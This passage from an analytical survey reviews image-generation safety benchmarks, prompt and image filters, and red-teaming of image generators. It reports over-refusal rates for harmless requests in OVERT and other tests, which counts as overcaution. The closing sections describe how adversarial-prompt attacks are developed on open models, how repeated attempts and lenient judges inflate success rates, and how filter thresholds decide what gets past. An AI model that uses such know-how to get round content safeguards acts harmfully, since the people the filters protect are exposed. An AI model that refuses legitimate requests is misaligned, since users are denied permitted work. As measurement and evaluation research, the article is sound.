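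The open models never refused requests for pictures. Peng and colleagues single out image editing as the weakest of the seven tasks, but it is safer to call it a weak spot. Bagel's edits were safe in 45.0% of cases, compared with 63.6% of the pictures it made from written requests. However, Bagel did even worse (38.5%) when answering harmful written questions about harmless pictures, and only three of the models tested could do every task.

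Edited pictures are also harder to judge. The automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 93.0% of edits when it had information about what the user wanted, but on only 79.9% when it had just the edited picture. Many harmful edits are small, and a slight change to someone's face or body is hard to recognize as harmful without knowing why it was made.

The two benchmarks give conflicting results on whether pictures are a bigger problem than text. On UniSAFE, Bagel failed more often on pictures (66.8%) than on text (54.5%). On Uni-SafeBench, it failed less often on picture requests (36%) than on text requests (49%). The model was the same, so the difference must come from the requests and the judging. Any claim that unified models in general are less safe with pictures needs to account for Bagel's conflicting results.

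### Image benchmarks from 2022 to 2026

Benchmarks for images alone are older than those for text and images together. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of the first, I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), a set of 4,703 requests from real users of image generators. The requests are sorted into seven categories, including violence, self-harm and sexual content. Automatic detectors scored the resulting images.

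I2P mainly tested whether image generators produce obscene or violent images that users didn't ask for. The main target was Stable Diffusion, an open model trained on a huge and largely unfiltered collection of web pictures. Schramowski and colleagues found that it did produce such images. In a separate experiment, they used the same neutral wording to ask for bodies from 50 countries, with 100 images for each. On average, 35% of the images showed nudity, but for Japan the figure was over 75%. When they searched the training data for pictures close to the prompt for Japan, 90% of the results were explicit.

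A year later, Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (HEIM), ran the same tests on 26 generators, covering 12 aspects of performance. Earlier evaluations had covered only 11% of the possible pairings of model and aspect. HEIM included safety in a general evaluation, alongside aspects such as beauty and speed, but added little to the methods for measuring it. For "toxicity" it reused I2P and automatic detectors. Human raters scored how well a picture matched its description and how realistic, attractive and original it was, but not whether it was harmful.

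Some of HEIM's toxicity measures could also make a product look worse for having a stricter filter. One counts how often Stable Diffusion's own filter blacked out a picture, and another counts how often the DALL·E 2 service rejected a request. Both treat a block as a sign that the model tends towards harmful content.

*T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of harms than earlier benchmarks and adds human labelling. It has 2,669 test requests and covers toxicity, fairness and privacy, split into 44 categories. Privacy, which includes public figures, identity documents and intellectual property, was missing from both I2P and HEIM. Two annotators labelled each of 68,000 images, and a third stepped in when they disagreed.

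For fairness, Li and colleagues measure how far a model's pictures of people are from an equal split between groups:

$$\text{unfairness} = 1 - \frac{H(P)}{\log n}, \qquad H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of images that show group $x$, and $n$ is the number of groups. The score is 0 when all the shares are equal, because the entropy $H(P)$ is then largest, and 1 when every image shows the same group. A model that draws men 79% of the time, as GPT-4o did in OpenAI's test, would score 0.26. The formula treats equal shares as the ideal, so someone who wanted pictures of nurses to match the actual workforce would need a different measure.

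The labeled images also served to train a judge, ImageGuard. Li and colleagues compare judges by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The hypothetical classifier introduced earlier, with 60% precision and 75% recall, would score 0.67. On toxicity, ImageGuard scored 0.78 and GPT-4o 0.47. But this test favored ImageGuard, because a model had to name the right category as well as spot the harm, and ImageGuard had learned those categories in training. On UnsafeDiff, a set of images from other researchers, ImageGuard's lead was smaller, with a score of 0.69 to GPT-4o's 0.63.

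Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* that older sets contain many muddled requests that produce harmful pictures only by luck. They collected 12,251 candidate requests, had GPT-4o rewrite them clearly, and kept 6,432 in 14 categories. Annotators then noted which visible element would make the picture harmful for each request, so a judge given the note only has to check whether that element is there. A small model judging this way was right about 91.8% of the time.

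By Zhang and colleagues' measure, 74% of the images from their requests were harmful, compared with 51% for T2ISafety and 32% for I2P. Part of the gap arises because they had tested candidate requests on two generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and discarded those that failed to produce the intended harm. When they then ranked eight generators, Stable Diffusion 3 was the riskiest, at 92.3%.

That figure needs another adjustment before anyone compares it with rates from other studies. Zhang and colleagues made two pictures per request and counted the request as a success if either was harmful. If each picture has an independent chance $p$ of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is $1-(1-p)^2$. A generator that produces a harmful picture half the time would therefore score 75%, and a score of 92.3% could come from one that does so 72% of the time.

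Benchmarks with better requests and better judges still produce conflicting results. Li and colleagues found that SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, was the safest of their models on toxicity, with 82.6% of its images safe, compared with 56.8% for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. Zhang and colleagues found that SDXL produced harmful images for 82.0% of requests and version 1.4 for 79.0%. Li and colleagues ranked PixArt-α, another open model, among the worst for sexual content, but in Zhang and colleagues' test it had the lowest rate of explicit pornography of the eight models, 20.8%.

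The clearer requests may explain some of this, since a model that interprets text well will follow a clear request more fully. The judges also differ. Whatever the reason, a developer could choose the benchmark that makes its model look best without reporting a false result.

### Harm from what a picture enables

All of these image benchmarks look mainly for pictures that are offensive, illegal or infringing in what they show. FVH-Bench, from October 2026, is about functional visual harm, where the picture may look perfectly dull. Zhu and colleagues sort its 669 requests by what the picture would be used for:

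- *Action enablement*: helping someone carry out a dangerous act, for instance with a diagram.
- *Evidence fabrication*: making a false record or credential.
- *Interface simulation*: faking a chat or an app screen.
- *Authority mimicry*: making a misleading claim look official or expert.
- *Persuasive packaging*: turning a harmful message into something like a poster or an advertisement.

AI agents drafted 750 candidate requests, and Zhu and colleagues kept only those that at least four of five human reviewers approved. They did not require a request to have worked on any generator, so the high failure rates do not result from that kind of selection, whereas those in T2I-RiskyPrompt partly do.

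The 11 generators refused only 2.45% of requests on average. Three AI judges rated the resulting pictures from 1 to 5 on how fully they realised the harmful content, where the average was 4.46, and on how usable they would be for the harmful purpose. GPT Image 2 refused most often but had the highest scores, 4.93 for content and 4.20 for usability. Wan 2.7 Image refused 0.45% of requests and had the lowest scores, 3.68 and 3.46. On a sample of 300 pictures, the judges' scores closely followed those of human raters.

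Persuasive packaging scored 4.09 for usability, and fabricated evidence only 3.57. The gap fits Vinogradov's finding that generators copy the look of identity papers better than the details, since a poster, unlike an identity paper, has no details for anyone to check.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's answer could do the same job as a generated picture on 100 requests. For each picture, they wrote a plain-text version of the same content, leaving out colour, layout and style. Five trained raters scored both versions in sessions a week apart. The pictures scored higher for all five purposes, with the largest differences for fabricated evidence and simulated interfaces.

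That result is less surprising given that plain text is a poor way to forge a receipt, and a real forger without an image generator would use a template. The raters also judged how useful the outputs seemed, and nobody tried to deceive anyone with them. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that a company's tests on text cover the images its models generate. A model that will put false figures in a bank's statement layout is a bigger problem than one that will only write them out, and a text benchmark can't measure how much bigger.

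ShieldGemma 2 was not the only safety detector that did badly on this material. These are the main results on the same 500 harmful and 200 harmless pictures:

| Detector | What it sees | Harmful images flagged | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | Picture | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Picture | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Picture | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | Picture | 20.4% | 1.0% |
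| Llama Guard 4 | Request and picture | 43.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | Picture | 44.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general safety policy | Picture | 62.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with separate questions for each purpose | Picture | 90.8% | 0% |

ImageGuard, which performed best in T2ISafety, caught one in five harmful cases. Llama Guard 4's recall nearly tripled when it was given the request as well as the image. As with Peng and colleagues' edited photographs, the image alone often does not contain the evidence of harm.

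The last row is Zhu and colleagues' own method. For each of the five purposes, it checks whether the picture has relevant content, whether that content is substantively harmful, and whether the visual form supports the harm. It also checks for context that would make the picture innocent. A recall of 90.8% is impressive, but the checks follow the same five purposes as the benchmark, so the method was designed to find the kinds of harm being tested. The harmless pictures were also easy to classify, because they were everyday guides and notices with nothing suspicious in them. The method wrongly flagged none of the 200, but that is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, 60 million of the 4 billion images that people make with OpenAI's products each week would be wrongly flagged.

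### Why the better generators scored worse

On FVH-Bench, the generators that followed instructions best also produced the most harmful pictures. Across the 11 models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is because a fake record works only if the names are spelled correctly and the columns add up, and a dangerous diagram works only if the arrows point the right way. Zhu and colleagues checked this on individual pictures, controlling for the generator and the request. Pictures with good lettering and data tended to realise the harm more fully, and those with good layout tended to be more usable.

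The correlation therefore follows largely from the design. When a request is for something harmful and the model almost never refuses, doing the job well is nearly the same as doing harm, and the same judges scored both. The result shows that older generators did less harm because they drew poorly, and that companies added little other protection as the drawing improved. It does not show that better drawing weakens safeguards.

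Evidence from the other benchmarks is more mixed. Zhang and colleagues also found that the more capable of their eight models were generally riskier, though their screening favoured requests that two of the stronger models could carry out. Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.53 between image quality and attack success in UniSAFE, but they tested only four models, too few for the figure to mean much. Li and colleagues found no steady trend across versions of Stable Diffusion. On their privacy tests, version 3 was less safe than version 1.4, while SDXL, which was released between them, was safer than both. Greater capability makes harm possible, but a model's safety also depends on how its developer responds to that risk.

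### What a fixed list of requests cannot test

I2P suited the Stable Diffusion of 2022, which produced nudity that users hadn't asked for. It is of little use for testing a 2026 model that can typeset a convincing medical leaflet. The models tested also become outdated. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper covers eight open models, the oldest from 2022, and none of the commercial services that most people use.

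Developers can also improve their score on a public benchmark by blocking its exact requests or training on them, even if the product gets no safer. UniSAFE and Uni-SafeBench are both public. Zhu and colleagues will release their sensitive requests only to approved researchers, which protects the test and keeps a collection of harmful requests out of circulation, but also means fewer outsiders can check the results. They have also reported the problems to the companies, so a better score on the same 669 requests next year could mean only that the companies fixed those particular problems.

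These benchmarks also provide little information about how excessive caution makes a model less useful. Peng and colleagues do not cover wrongful refusals of innocent requests, though one of their results shows why these matter. Chameleon, an open unified model, had the highest overall safety score, 99.3%, but came last for usefulness on ordinary questions about pictures. FVH-Bench includes harmless pictures only to test the detectors, and does not measure how often a generator refuses a legitimate request, such as one for a genuine invoice.

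Finally, a fixed list mostly tests plain requests. The tester sends a request, records the result and moves on, whereas a person who badly wants a picture will reword the request and try again. Even UniSAFE's four-turn conversations follow a script that doesn't adapt to the model's responses. A good score is therefore little evidence that a model resists determined misuse, but a bad score is more informative because it means that plain requests were enough to get unsafe pictures.

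## How well prompt filters and output classifiers work

Benchmarks such as UniSAFE record whether a service produced an unsafe image, but they rarely identify which safeguard failed to stop it, so researchers also test the filters separately. They run each filter on requests or images that people have already labelled, then count how many unsafe ones it misses and how many safe ones it flags.

### Checking the request

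The simplest prompt filter is a word list, which blocks any request containing a listed term, regardless of context. If the list includes "breast", the filter will block a request for a leaflet about breast cancer. It will also pass a harmful request that contains no listed terms.

A text classifier is a small language model that developers have trained on thousands of labelled requests. It scores each new request, and the service blocks any that score above a threshold the operator chooses. A classifier can recognise harmful wording that isn't on any blocklist, but mostly for the kinds of harm in its training examples.

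In the most elaborate filters, a large language model checks the request against a written policy. The model can consider purpose and setting, such as whether a battle takes place in a video game. OpenAI was using text classifiers in April 2026 but had switched to this kind of check by September.

Jin, Weng and colleagues, in *JailbreakDiffBench*, compared ten prompt filters on 15,750 requests. The 10,000 harmless ones came from real users of image generators. The other 5,750 were harmful, including 2,000 adversarial prompts. These are some of the results ("with examples" means that the instructions to the model included sample requests):

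| Prompt filter | Type | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-Word-Matcher | Word list | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| DistilBERT Text Checker | Trained classifier | 63.5% | 2.2% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | Trained classifier | 83.5% | 14.6% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | Commercial service | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| Google Text Moderation | Commercial service | 75.9% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Language model | 84.0% | 13.8% |
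| GPT-4o-mini with examples | Language model | 76.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | Language model | 90.8% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with examples | Language model | 86.7% | 28.7% |

The word list's main fault was that it missed many harmful requests, catching only 30.5% of sexual requests and 8.1% of those about illegal activities. Its false alarm rate was low, at 1.6%, probably because harmless requests from real users seldom contain the listed words. Jin and colleagues, who reported that rate, nevertheless criticize the list for raising many false alarms.

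The trained classifiers' performance varied a lot by type of harm. One that is not in the table caught 68% of sexual requests but only 3% of those about illegal activities. GPT-4o did well on nearly every type of harm. It caught 88% of copyright requests, while OpenAI's moderation service, which may not have been meant to look for copyright problems, caught 5%. But GPT-4o also blocked more than half of the harmless requests, which would make it useless as a filter. The cheaper version of GPT-4o was much better at balancing catching harmful requests with allowing harmless ones. For both models, the added examples roughly halved the false alarms. Llama Guard 3, a language model built for moderation, flagged no requests, harmful or harmless, which looks more like a fault in the set-up than a property of the filter.

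OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that moderates text using whatever written policy the operator supplies, but acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better. The model also needs more time and computing power than those classifiers.

All these scores depend on the labels. Jin and colleagues had people recheck I2P, the 2022 benchmark, and they judged 36.3% of its prompts to be safe or irrelevant, although the original labels had assigned those prompts to a category of harm. A filter that correctly allows them gets a worse score in any study that uses the original labels.

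### Checking the picture

The first widely used open output classifier came with Stable Diffusion in 2022. Its developers had not documented it, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code how it operates. A network called CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, turns the finished picture into a vector, a long list of numbers. The program then compares this vector with 17 stored ones, each made from a word or phrase for forbidden content. It blocks the picture if

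$$\frac{v \cdot c_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert c_i\rVert} > \tau_i \quad \text{for any } i = 1,\dots,17$$

Here $v$ is the picture's vector, $c_i$ is a stored vector and $\tau_i$ is the threshold for that concept. The left side is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Three other vectors represent depictions of children. If the picture's vector is close to any of them, the program lowers the 17 thresholds and so blocks more readily.

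The developers had released only the vectors, not the phrases they encoded. Rando and colleagues recovered the phrases and found that all 17 concerned sexual content, so the checker did not screen for violence or gore.

The method also produced some strange false alarms. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. CLIP places pictures of Trump near one of the forbidden concepts, and the checker uses no other information.

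Newer output classifiers are often vision-language models, which take in a picture and text together. The operator writes a policy, and the model checks whether the picture breaks it. In principle, the operator can then change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared five older classifiers with three vision-language models on about 10,000 images. Roughly half came from the web and half from a gallery of AI-generated pictures. Three of the researchers labelled the images using 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E.

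Several of the older classifiers did worse on generated pictures than on web images. On sexual content, the Stable Diffusion checker's F1 fell from 0.833 on web images to 0.727 on generated ones, and NSFW_Detector, which was trained only on web images, fell from 0.783 to 0.678. One cause was that the older classifiers often missed nudity in artistic pictures, which are common among generated images. A classifier trained on generated pictures improved from 0.692 on web images to 0.815 on generated ones. F1 also depends on the mix of safe and unsafe pictures, which differed between the two sources, so the exact size of these changes is uncertain. But the fact that the scores changed in opposite directions fits the explanation that a classifier works best on the kind of picture it was trained on.

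GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, had the best overall F1, 0.709, and scored almost the same on web and generated images. Its F1 was 0.61 when Qu and colleagues asked only whether an image was safe, and 0.71 when they supplied definitions and told the model to disregard its own.

Hateful images were among the hardest to classify, and GPT-4V did worse on them than on any other category. It missed 14% of them and wrongly flagged 43% of the harmless pictures in that category. Q16, an older CLIP-based classifier, missed 31% and wrongly flagged 17%. The labels were only moderately reliable. Agreement among the three annotators across all categories was 0.47, where 1 is perfect, so some of the classifiers' apparent mistakes are on images that people also disagree about.

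Jin and colleagues also tested image checkers on 6,000 harmless and 5,439 violating pictures, all AI-generated. GPT-4o caught 86.4% of the violations and wrongly blocked 2.9% of the harmless pictures. The Multihead Detector, an older CLIP-based classifier, came second, catching 53.5% of the violations and wrongly blocking 4.2% of the harmless pictures. Microsoft's commercial service caught 21.4% and wrongly blocked almost nothing. OpenAI's moderation service caught 4.0%.

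*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (March 2026) found that OpenAI's service agreed with human labels on 89.2% of 400 generated pictures, the best of three checkers, but in Jin and colleagues' test it was right on only 54.2%. General differences in difficulty cannot explain the gap, because the Multihead Detector got similar results in both studies (73.5% and 75.7%). Perhaps one set contained kinds of violations that OpenAI's service does not cover, or one team used the service wrongly. Someone choosing a filter from either study alone would have thought the evidence was more settled than it is.

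More recent models built for moderation have not obviously improved on GPT-4V. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, along with two new models of its own, on UnsafeBench's test set of about 2,000 images. The best of the six had an F1 score of 0.624, and Llama Guard 4 scored 0.071. The larger of the two new models scored 0.641.

A general-purpose model may be better, but it is slow and expensive to run on every picture. In 2024, GPT-4V took 50 minutes and about $20 to classify 1,000 images. At that rate, a million images would cost $20,000. In Song and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash took about six seconds per decision, while their own small model took less than a fifth of a second.

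### A million pictures a day

Suppose a service makes a million pictures a day, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) break the rules. Its output classifier has a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 44%, the highest recall Zhu and colleagues found when they tested ready-made detectors on functional visual harm.

The classifier catches 440 of the 1,000 violating pictures. It also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 1%, so about 4% of its 10,430 blocks are correct. At 30 seconds per picture, a reviewer would need 87 hours to check one day's blocks, and people using OpenAI's products make hundreds of times as many pictures a day as the one million counted here.

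The operator can move the classifier's threshold. The table below shows the effect, assuming that the scores for harmless and for violating pictures follow two bell curves of the same width. Real scores are messier, but moving the threshold to catch more violating pictures still blocks more harmless ones.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Violations caught | Violations missed | Harmless pictures blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
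|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 18% | 0.1% | 180 | 820 | 999 | 15% |
| As in the example | 44% | 1% | 440 | 560 | 9,990 | 4% |
| Lower | 70% | 5% | 700 | 300 | 49,950 | 1% |

Going from the middle row to the bottom one catches 260 more violations but also blocks almost 40,000 more harmless pictures. That may be justified for CSAM, where missing a violation is far worse than blocking a harmless picture, but it is hard to justify for cartoon violence.

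Two of the text filters that Jin and colleagues tested show how much the threshold affects recall, the share of harmful requests caught. At the settings tested, Google's service caught 76% and OpenAI's caught 44%. They also measured how often each filter scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one, which does not depend on the threshold. OpenAI's did so 93% of the time and Google's 91%. OpenAI's service was therefore slightly better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but its threshold was more lenient. An operator who lowered it would catch more harmful requests.

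To choose a sensible threshold, an operator needs to know both error rates, and vendors often don't provide them. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes this problem for classifiers that detect CSAM. Some vendors train on real abuse material, while others use indirect signs such as apparent age. The two approaches produce different errors, but a buyer typically cannot tell which one a vendor uses or how often the classifier misses AI-generated material.

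### Harmless pictures that get blocked

The harmless requests in Jin and colleagues' test were mostly easy. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on requests that sound risky but are not, such as one for a tutorial picture about fireworks in the game Minecraft. A language model drafted the requests, and people checked a sample. The researchers then kept those that the unified model Chameleon tended to refuse. For comparison, they also made a harmful version of each request in the smaller set used for testing.

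| Service | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL·E 3 for developers | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with its checker | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Cheng and colleagues chose these requests because they were likely to cause trouble, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. In OpenAI's March 2025 test, the filters refused 5.9% of acceptable requests.

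Services that handled harmful requests more safely generally refused more harmless ones too. Cheng and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off, but their table gives some reason to doubt that, since the developer version of DALL·E 3 refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than FLUX or Imagen. An operator adjusting a given filter can only trade one kind of error for the other, but a better filter can reduce both.

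The type of filter also affects which requests a system handles wrongly. FLUX, which relied on a check of the finished picture, refused 97% of harmful requests for violence, but also 86.5% of harmless ones that merely sounded violent. It refused only 5% of harmful requests for confidential information about organisations, since a picture of a document doesn't show whether anyone had a right to its contents. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, which also checks the words, refused 94% of those harmful requests, but it refused 91% of the harmless ones on the same subject too, so checking the words didn't help it much to tell them apart.

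Both services refused a larger share of harmless requests about illegal activities than harmful ones (72.5% versus 58.4% for FLUX, and 74% versus 67% for ChatGPT). In one pair, a request for a video game scene about drug smuggling was refused, while the realistic version was accepted.

Medical, artistic and news pictures are harder still, because the same nudity or blood can be fine in a textbook and out of place in a children's app. The right decision depends on the operator's policy as well as the picture. Song and colleagues built a test around this, using 265 images that are each judged under several policies. One policy, for example, allows nudity only in medical or educational material, while a family policy bans it. For 262 of the images, the right answer is "block" under some policies and "pass" under others.

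Their main score is the share of policy pairs for which a model gets both verdicts right, so a model that always gives a picture the same verdict under both policies scores zero. Six existing moderation models scored between 1.6% and 10.5%. Gemini 3 Flash reached 50.6%, and Song and colleagues' own model, trained on such pairs, reached 72.1%. People judged 89% of the individual cases correctly. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tested models on closely matched safe and unsafe pictures and similarly found that they overfit to the policy they learned in training. So an operator who adds an exception for medical images to the written policy cannot assume that the moderation model will apply it.

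Song and colleagues report results by type of risk, not by type of exception, so their scores don't show how often a moderator blocks medical diagrams or news photographs. For art, UnsafeBench has some evidence of the opposite error, in which older classifiers passed nudity that Qu and colleagues had labelled unsafe. They applied the same standard to every style and acknowledge that this is open to debate. A museum would label many of those pictures safe, and some of the misses would then count as correct decisions.

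The newest figures on over-blocking are no better. *Multi2AV-Safety* (August 2026) tested six moderation models on 428 pairs of a picture and a text that are harmless together, though one part may look unsafe by itself. The best model, the researchers' own, wrongly flagged 42.5% of the pairs, and another flagged 78.3%. Like the cases in OVERT, these pairs were chosen to be difficult.

### Why one filter's score does not predict the service's

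Most services use more than one filter, so what reaches the user depends on whether the filters miss the same things. In OpenAI's April 2026 card, the image check missed 87 of the 685 violating pictures in instant mode, and the prompt check missed 156. The number that got past both could therefore have been anywhere from 0 to 87. It was 27, compared with about 20 expected if the checks made their mistakes independently. In thinking mode, 58 pictures got past both, compared with 56 expected.

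Of these requests, OpenAI's two checks missed mostly different ones, so using both worked much better than using either alone. Two other filters with the same individual scores could give far less protection together, for example if both were trained on similar data.

An overall score can also hide large differences between harms. OpenAI's September card gives, for each category, the share of hostile requests that the safeguards blocked and the share that ended in an unsafe picture shown to the user. For the Sunburst version of the model, these shares were 89.1% and 0.52% for sexual content, and 10.2% and 2.86% for wrongdoing such as crime. If every blocked request would have produced a violation, the safeguards caught over 99% of the sexual material but only about 78% of the wrongdoing. The rates of unsafe pictures differ less than the filters' performance because the generator produced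 safe pictures for most of the wrongdoing requests.

Prompts that get past the filters don't always produce harmful pictures. Jin and colleagues tested several published methods of writing adversarial prompts on seven open generators, each protected by a prompt check and an image check. With two of the methods, between 50% and 59% of the prompts passed both checks, but at most 8.25% of the prompts produced a harmful picture, probably because rewriting them to avoid the filters had often removed the harmful content too. Counting every pass as a success would have overstated the success rate of these two methods at least sixfold.

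False alarms add up across filters, because a service normally blocks a picture if any one of them flags it. Two independent checks that each wrongly block 1% of harmless pictures will together block 1.99%. In the example of a million pictures a day, that is almost 20,000 harmless pictures, instead of 9,990 with one check.

Even two products with the same generator can behave very differently. Cheng and colleagues found that DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused harmless requests almost three times as often as the other version they tested. The requests came from the same set, though the researchers tried only half as many in ChatGPT. They suspect that both versions used the same filtering mechanisms and that OpenAI set stricter rules in ChatGPT because it serves the general public.

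## Adversarial prompts and the problem of scoring the results

Researchers who study adversarial prompts keep changing a request, as a determined user would, until the system fails or their budget runs out. Their papers report some of the most alarming figures about image generators, including a success rate of 85.71% against DALL·E 3. Many of these figures come from automatic judges, and in September 2026 Kharlapenko and colleagues showed that several of the judges perform badly.

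### What the tester can see

A tester who has a model's weights can use its internal calculations to search for a prompt that makes it produce a prohibited image. Outsiders can do this only with open-weight models. Such experiments show how little it can take to make the generator alone produce a violation. They usually leave out the filters that a commercial service adds, so they are direct evidence about a service only if it runs the same weights with no other protection.

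Like a customer, a tester who sees only outputs sends requests and gets back pictures, refusals or error messages. A forbidden picture shows that the service has failed. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the tester rarely learns which safeguard caused it, and companies often change their safeguards without saying how. Some services are hard to test even this way; Kharlapenko and colleagues left out Midjourney because it has no public interface suitable for controlled tests.

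Many researchers save effort by developing a method on one model, usually an open one, and treating its success there as a guide to commercial services. Kharlapenko and colleagues reran three published methods on the open models used in the original papers. The methods worked on 92% to 100% of requests, close to the published figures. Against DALL·E 3, the methods' own judges and human reviewers both put the success rate of all three at 0%, so bad scoring doesn't explain the difference.

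The filters probably explain the difference. In a more controlled experiment, the same team combined an open FLUX model with OpenAI's moderation filter, whose strictness they could adjust. Two attack methods trained against a lenient setting produced violations in 8.3% and 13.0% of images at that setting. At a strict setting, both rates fell to 0% with the same generator. Training against the open model also didn't help against a commercial one. Extra training raised one attacking model's success rate on the FLUX system from 3.9% to 6.8% of requests, but on DALL·E 3 the trained version did slightly worse than the untrained one (5.4% against 6.2%).

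Those zeros don't prove that DALL·E 3 is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a failed attack provides. If a method succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a failure lowers the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds, a failure is no evidence either way. Failure is also uninformative when a method almost never succeeds against any well-defended service.

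### One image, three images, fifty images

Researchers use "attack success rate" for several different quantities. Some count the share of images that are violations. Others count the share of requests that led to at least one violation, after anything from one try to several hundred. For $K$ independent tries, the formula given earlier for two pictures per request becomes

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each image has a 2% chance of being a violation, the chance of getting at least one violation is 5.9% in three tries and 64% in fifty. A paper could report any of these three numbers for the same service.

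The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. If 2% of requests always worked and the rest never did, fifty tries would still succeed on only 2% of requests. Real systems fall between these two cases, so nobody can convert a published best-of-fifty rate into a rate per image without knowing how the chances vary between requests. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in a text model. As they made its answers more random, the single-try success rate stayed near 20% over most of the range, but the best-of-49 rate kept rising. More requests had gone from practically no chance of success to a small chance, which can be enough to produce a success within 49 tries.

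Chouldechova and colleagues also found a published comparison that depended on this difference. The paper reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival against the same text model, but its own method was allowed 392 answers per request and the rival only one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. In another test, the team sent plain harmful requests to a text model fifty times each, with no attack method, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published methods had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

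Scoring an attack by its most successful try is reasonable for some purposes. Someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate needs only one picture and can keep trying, at least until the company suspends the account. The rate per image is more useful for estimating how much material gets past the filters. With either measure, a comparison between two services or two methods has to use the same number of tries for both.

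Repeated attempts also make it more likely that the judge will record a false success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless images, a tester who generates fifty harmless images has an almost 40% chance of getting at least one flagged. A method that makes many attempts can therefore seem effective even if it never produces a violation.

### Checking the judges against people

Kharlapenko and colleagues at the company White Circle collected human labels for about 1,300 images from several commercial services. Annotators marked each image as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and only explicit violations counted. The team then ran judges from earlier research on the labelled images, usually with the settings from the original papers, and compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general Google model that scored each image against strict written criteria for the harm in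 question.

These are the results for nudity, with precision first and recall second:

| Judge | DALL·E 3 | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana 2 | Leonardo.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 67% / 8% | 71% / 24% | 17% / 5% | 88% / 55% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 25% / 11% | 63% / 57% | 28% / 77% | 70% / 95% |
| Q16 | 27% / 57% | 80% / 19% | 22% / 9% | 58% / 87% |
| InternVL2 | 35% / 79% | 33% / 95% | 29% / 95% | 70% / 83% |
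| Gemini 2.5 Flash with criteria | 67% / 70% | 68% / 71% | 56% / 91% | 87% / 76% |
| Share of images that were violations | 28% | 33% | 25% | 53% |

On the three better-defended services, both older judges are unreliable. NudeNet misses most violations, so a study that relies on it could report that a service is safe when it isn't. InternVL2 catches most violations, but about two thirds of the images it flags are not explicit violations, so a study using it will report far too many successful attacks.

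All five judges score much higher on Leonardo.ai, where more than half the images were violations. This is partly because precision rises when violations are common, which also lets poor judges score fairly well. Another detector, from an earlier red-teaming system, has a recall of 100% on all four services and a precision equal to the share of violations in each set, as a detector would if it flagged practically every image. Its F1 on Leonardo.ai is still 0.69, slightly above NudeNet's 0.68.

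Gemini's scores are better, but the results depend heavily on the cutoff. On a related set of 582 images, raising the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 increased precision from 70% to 95% but reduced recall from 84% to 39%. A newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. At the 0.7 cutoff, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only 30% of the violations. Safety training that makes a model decline sexual material also makes it unreliable for judging that material. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to judge or returned an error on 261 of the 582 images, and GPT-4.1 refused 242.

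### Earlier results under a better judge

Kharlapenko and colleagues next ran three earlier methods with the judges those methods normally use, and had Gemini rescore the same images. They ran the methods from Hong and colleagues (2024) and Xu and colleagues (2025) against the FLUX system at its lenient setting, and the method from Cao and colleagues (2025) against DALL·E 3.

| Method | Success by its usual judge | Success by Gemini with criteria |
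|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| Xu and colleagues | 55 of 75 requests (73.3%) | 5 of 75 requests (6.7%) |
| Cao and colleagues | 17 of 33 requests (52%) | 3 of 990 images (0.3%) |

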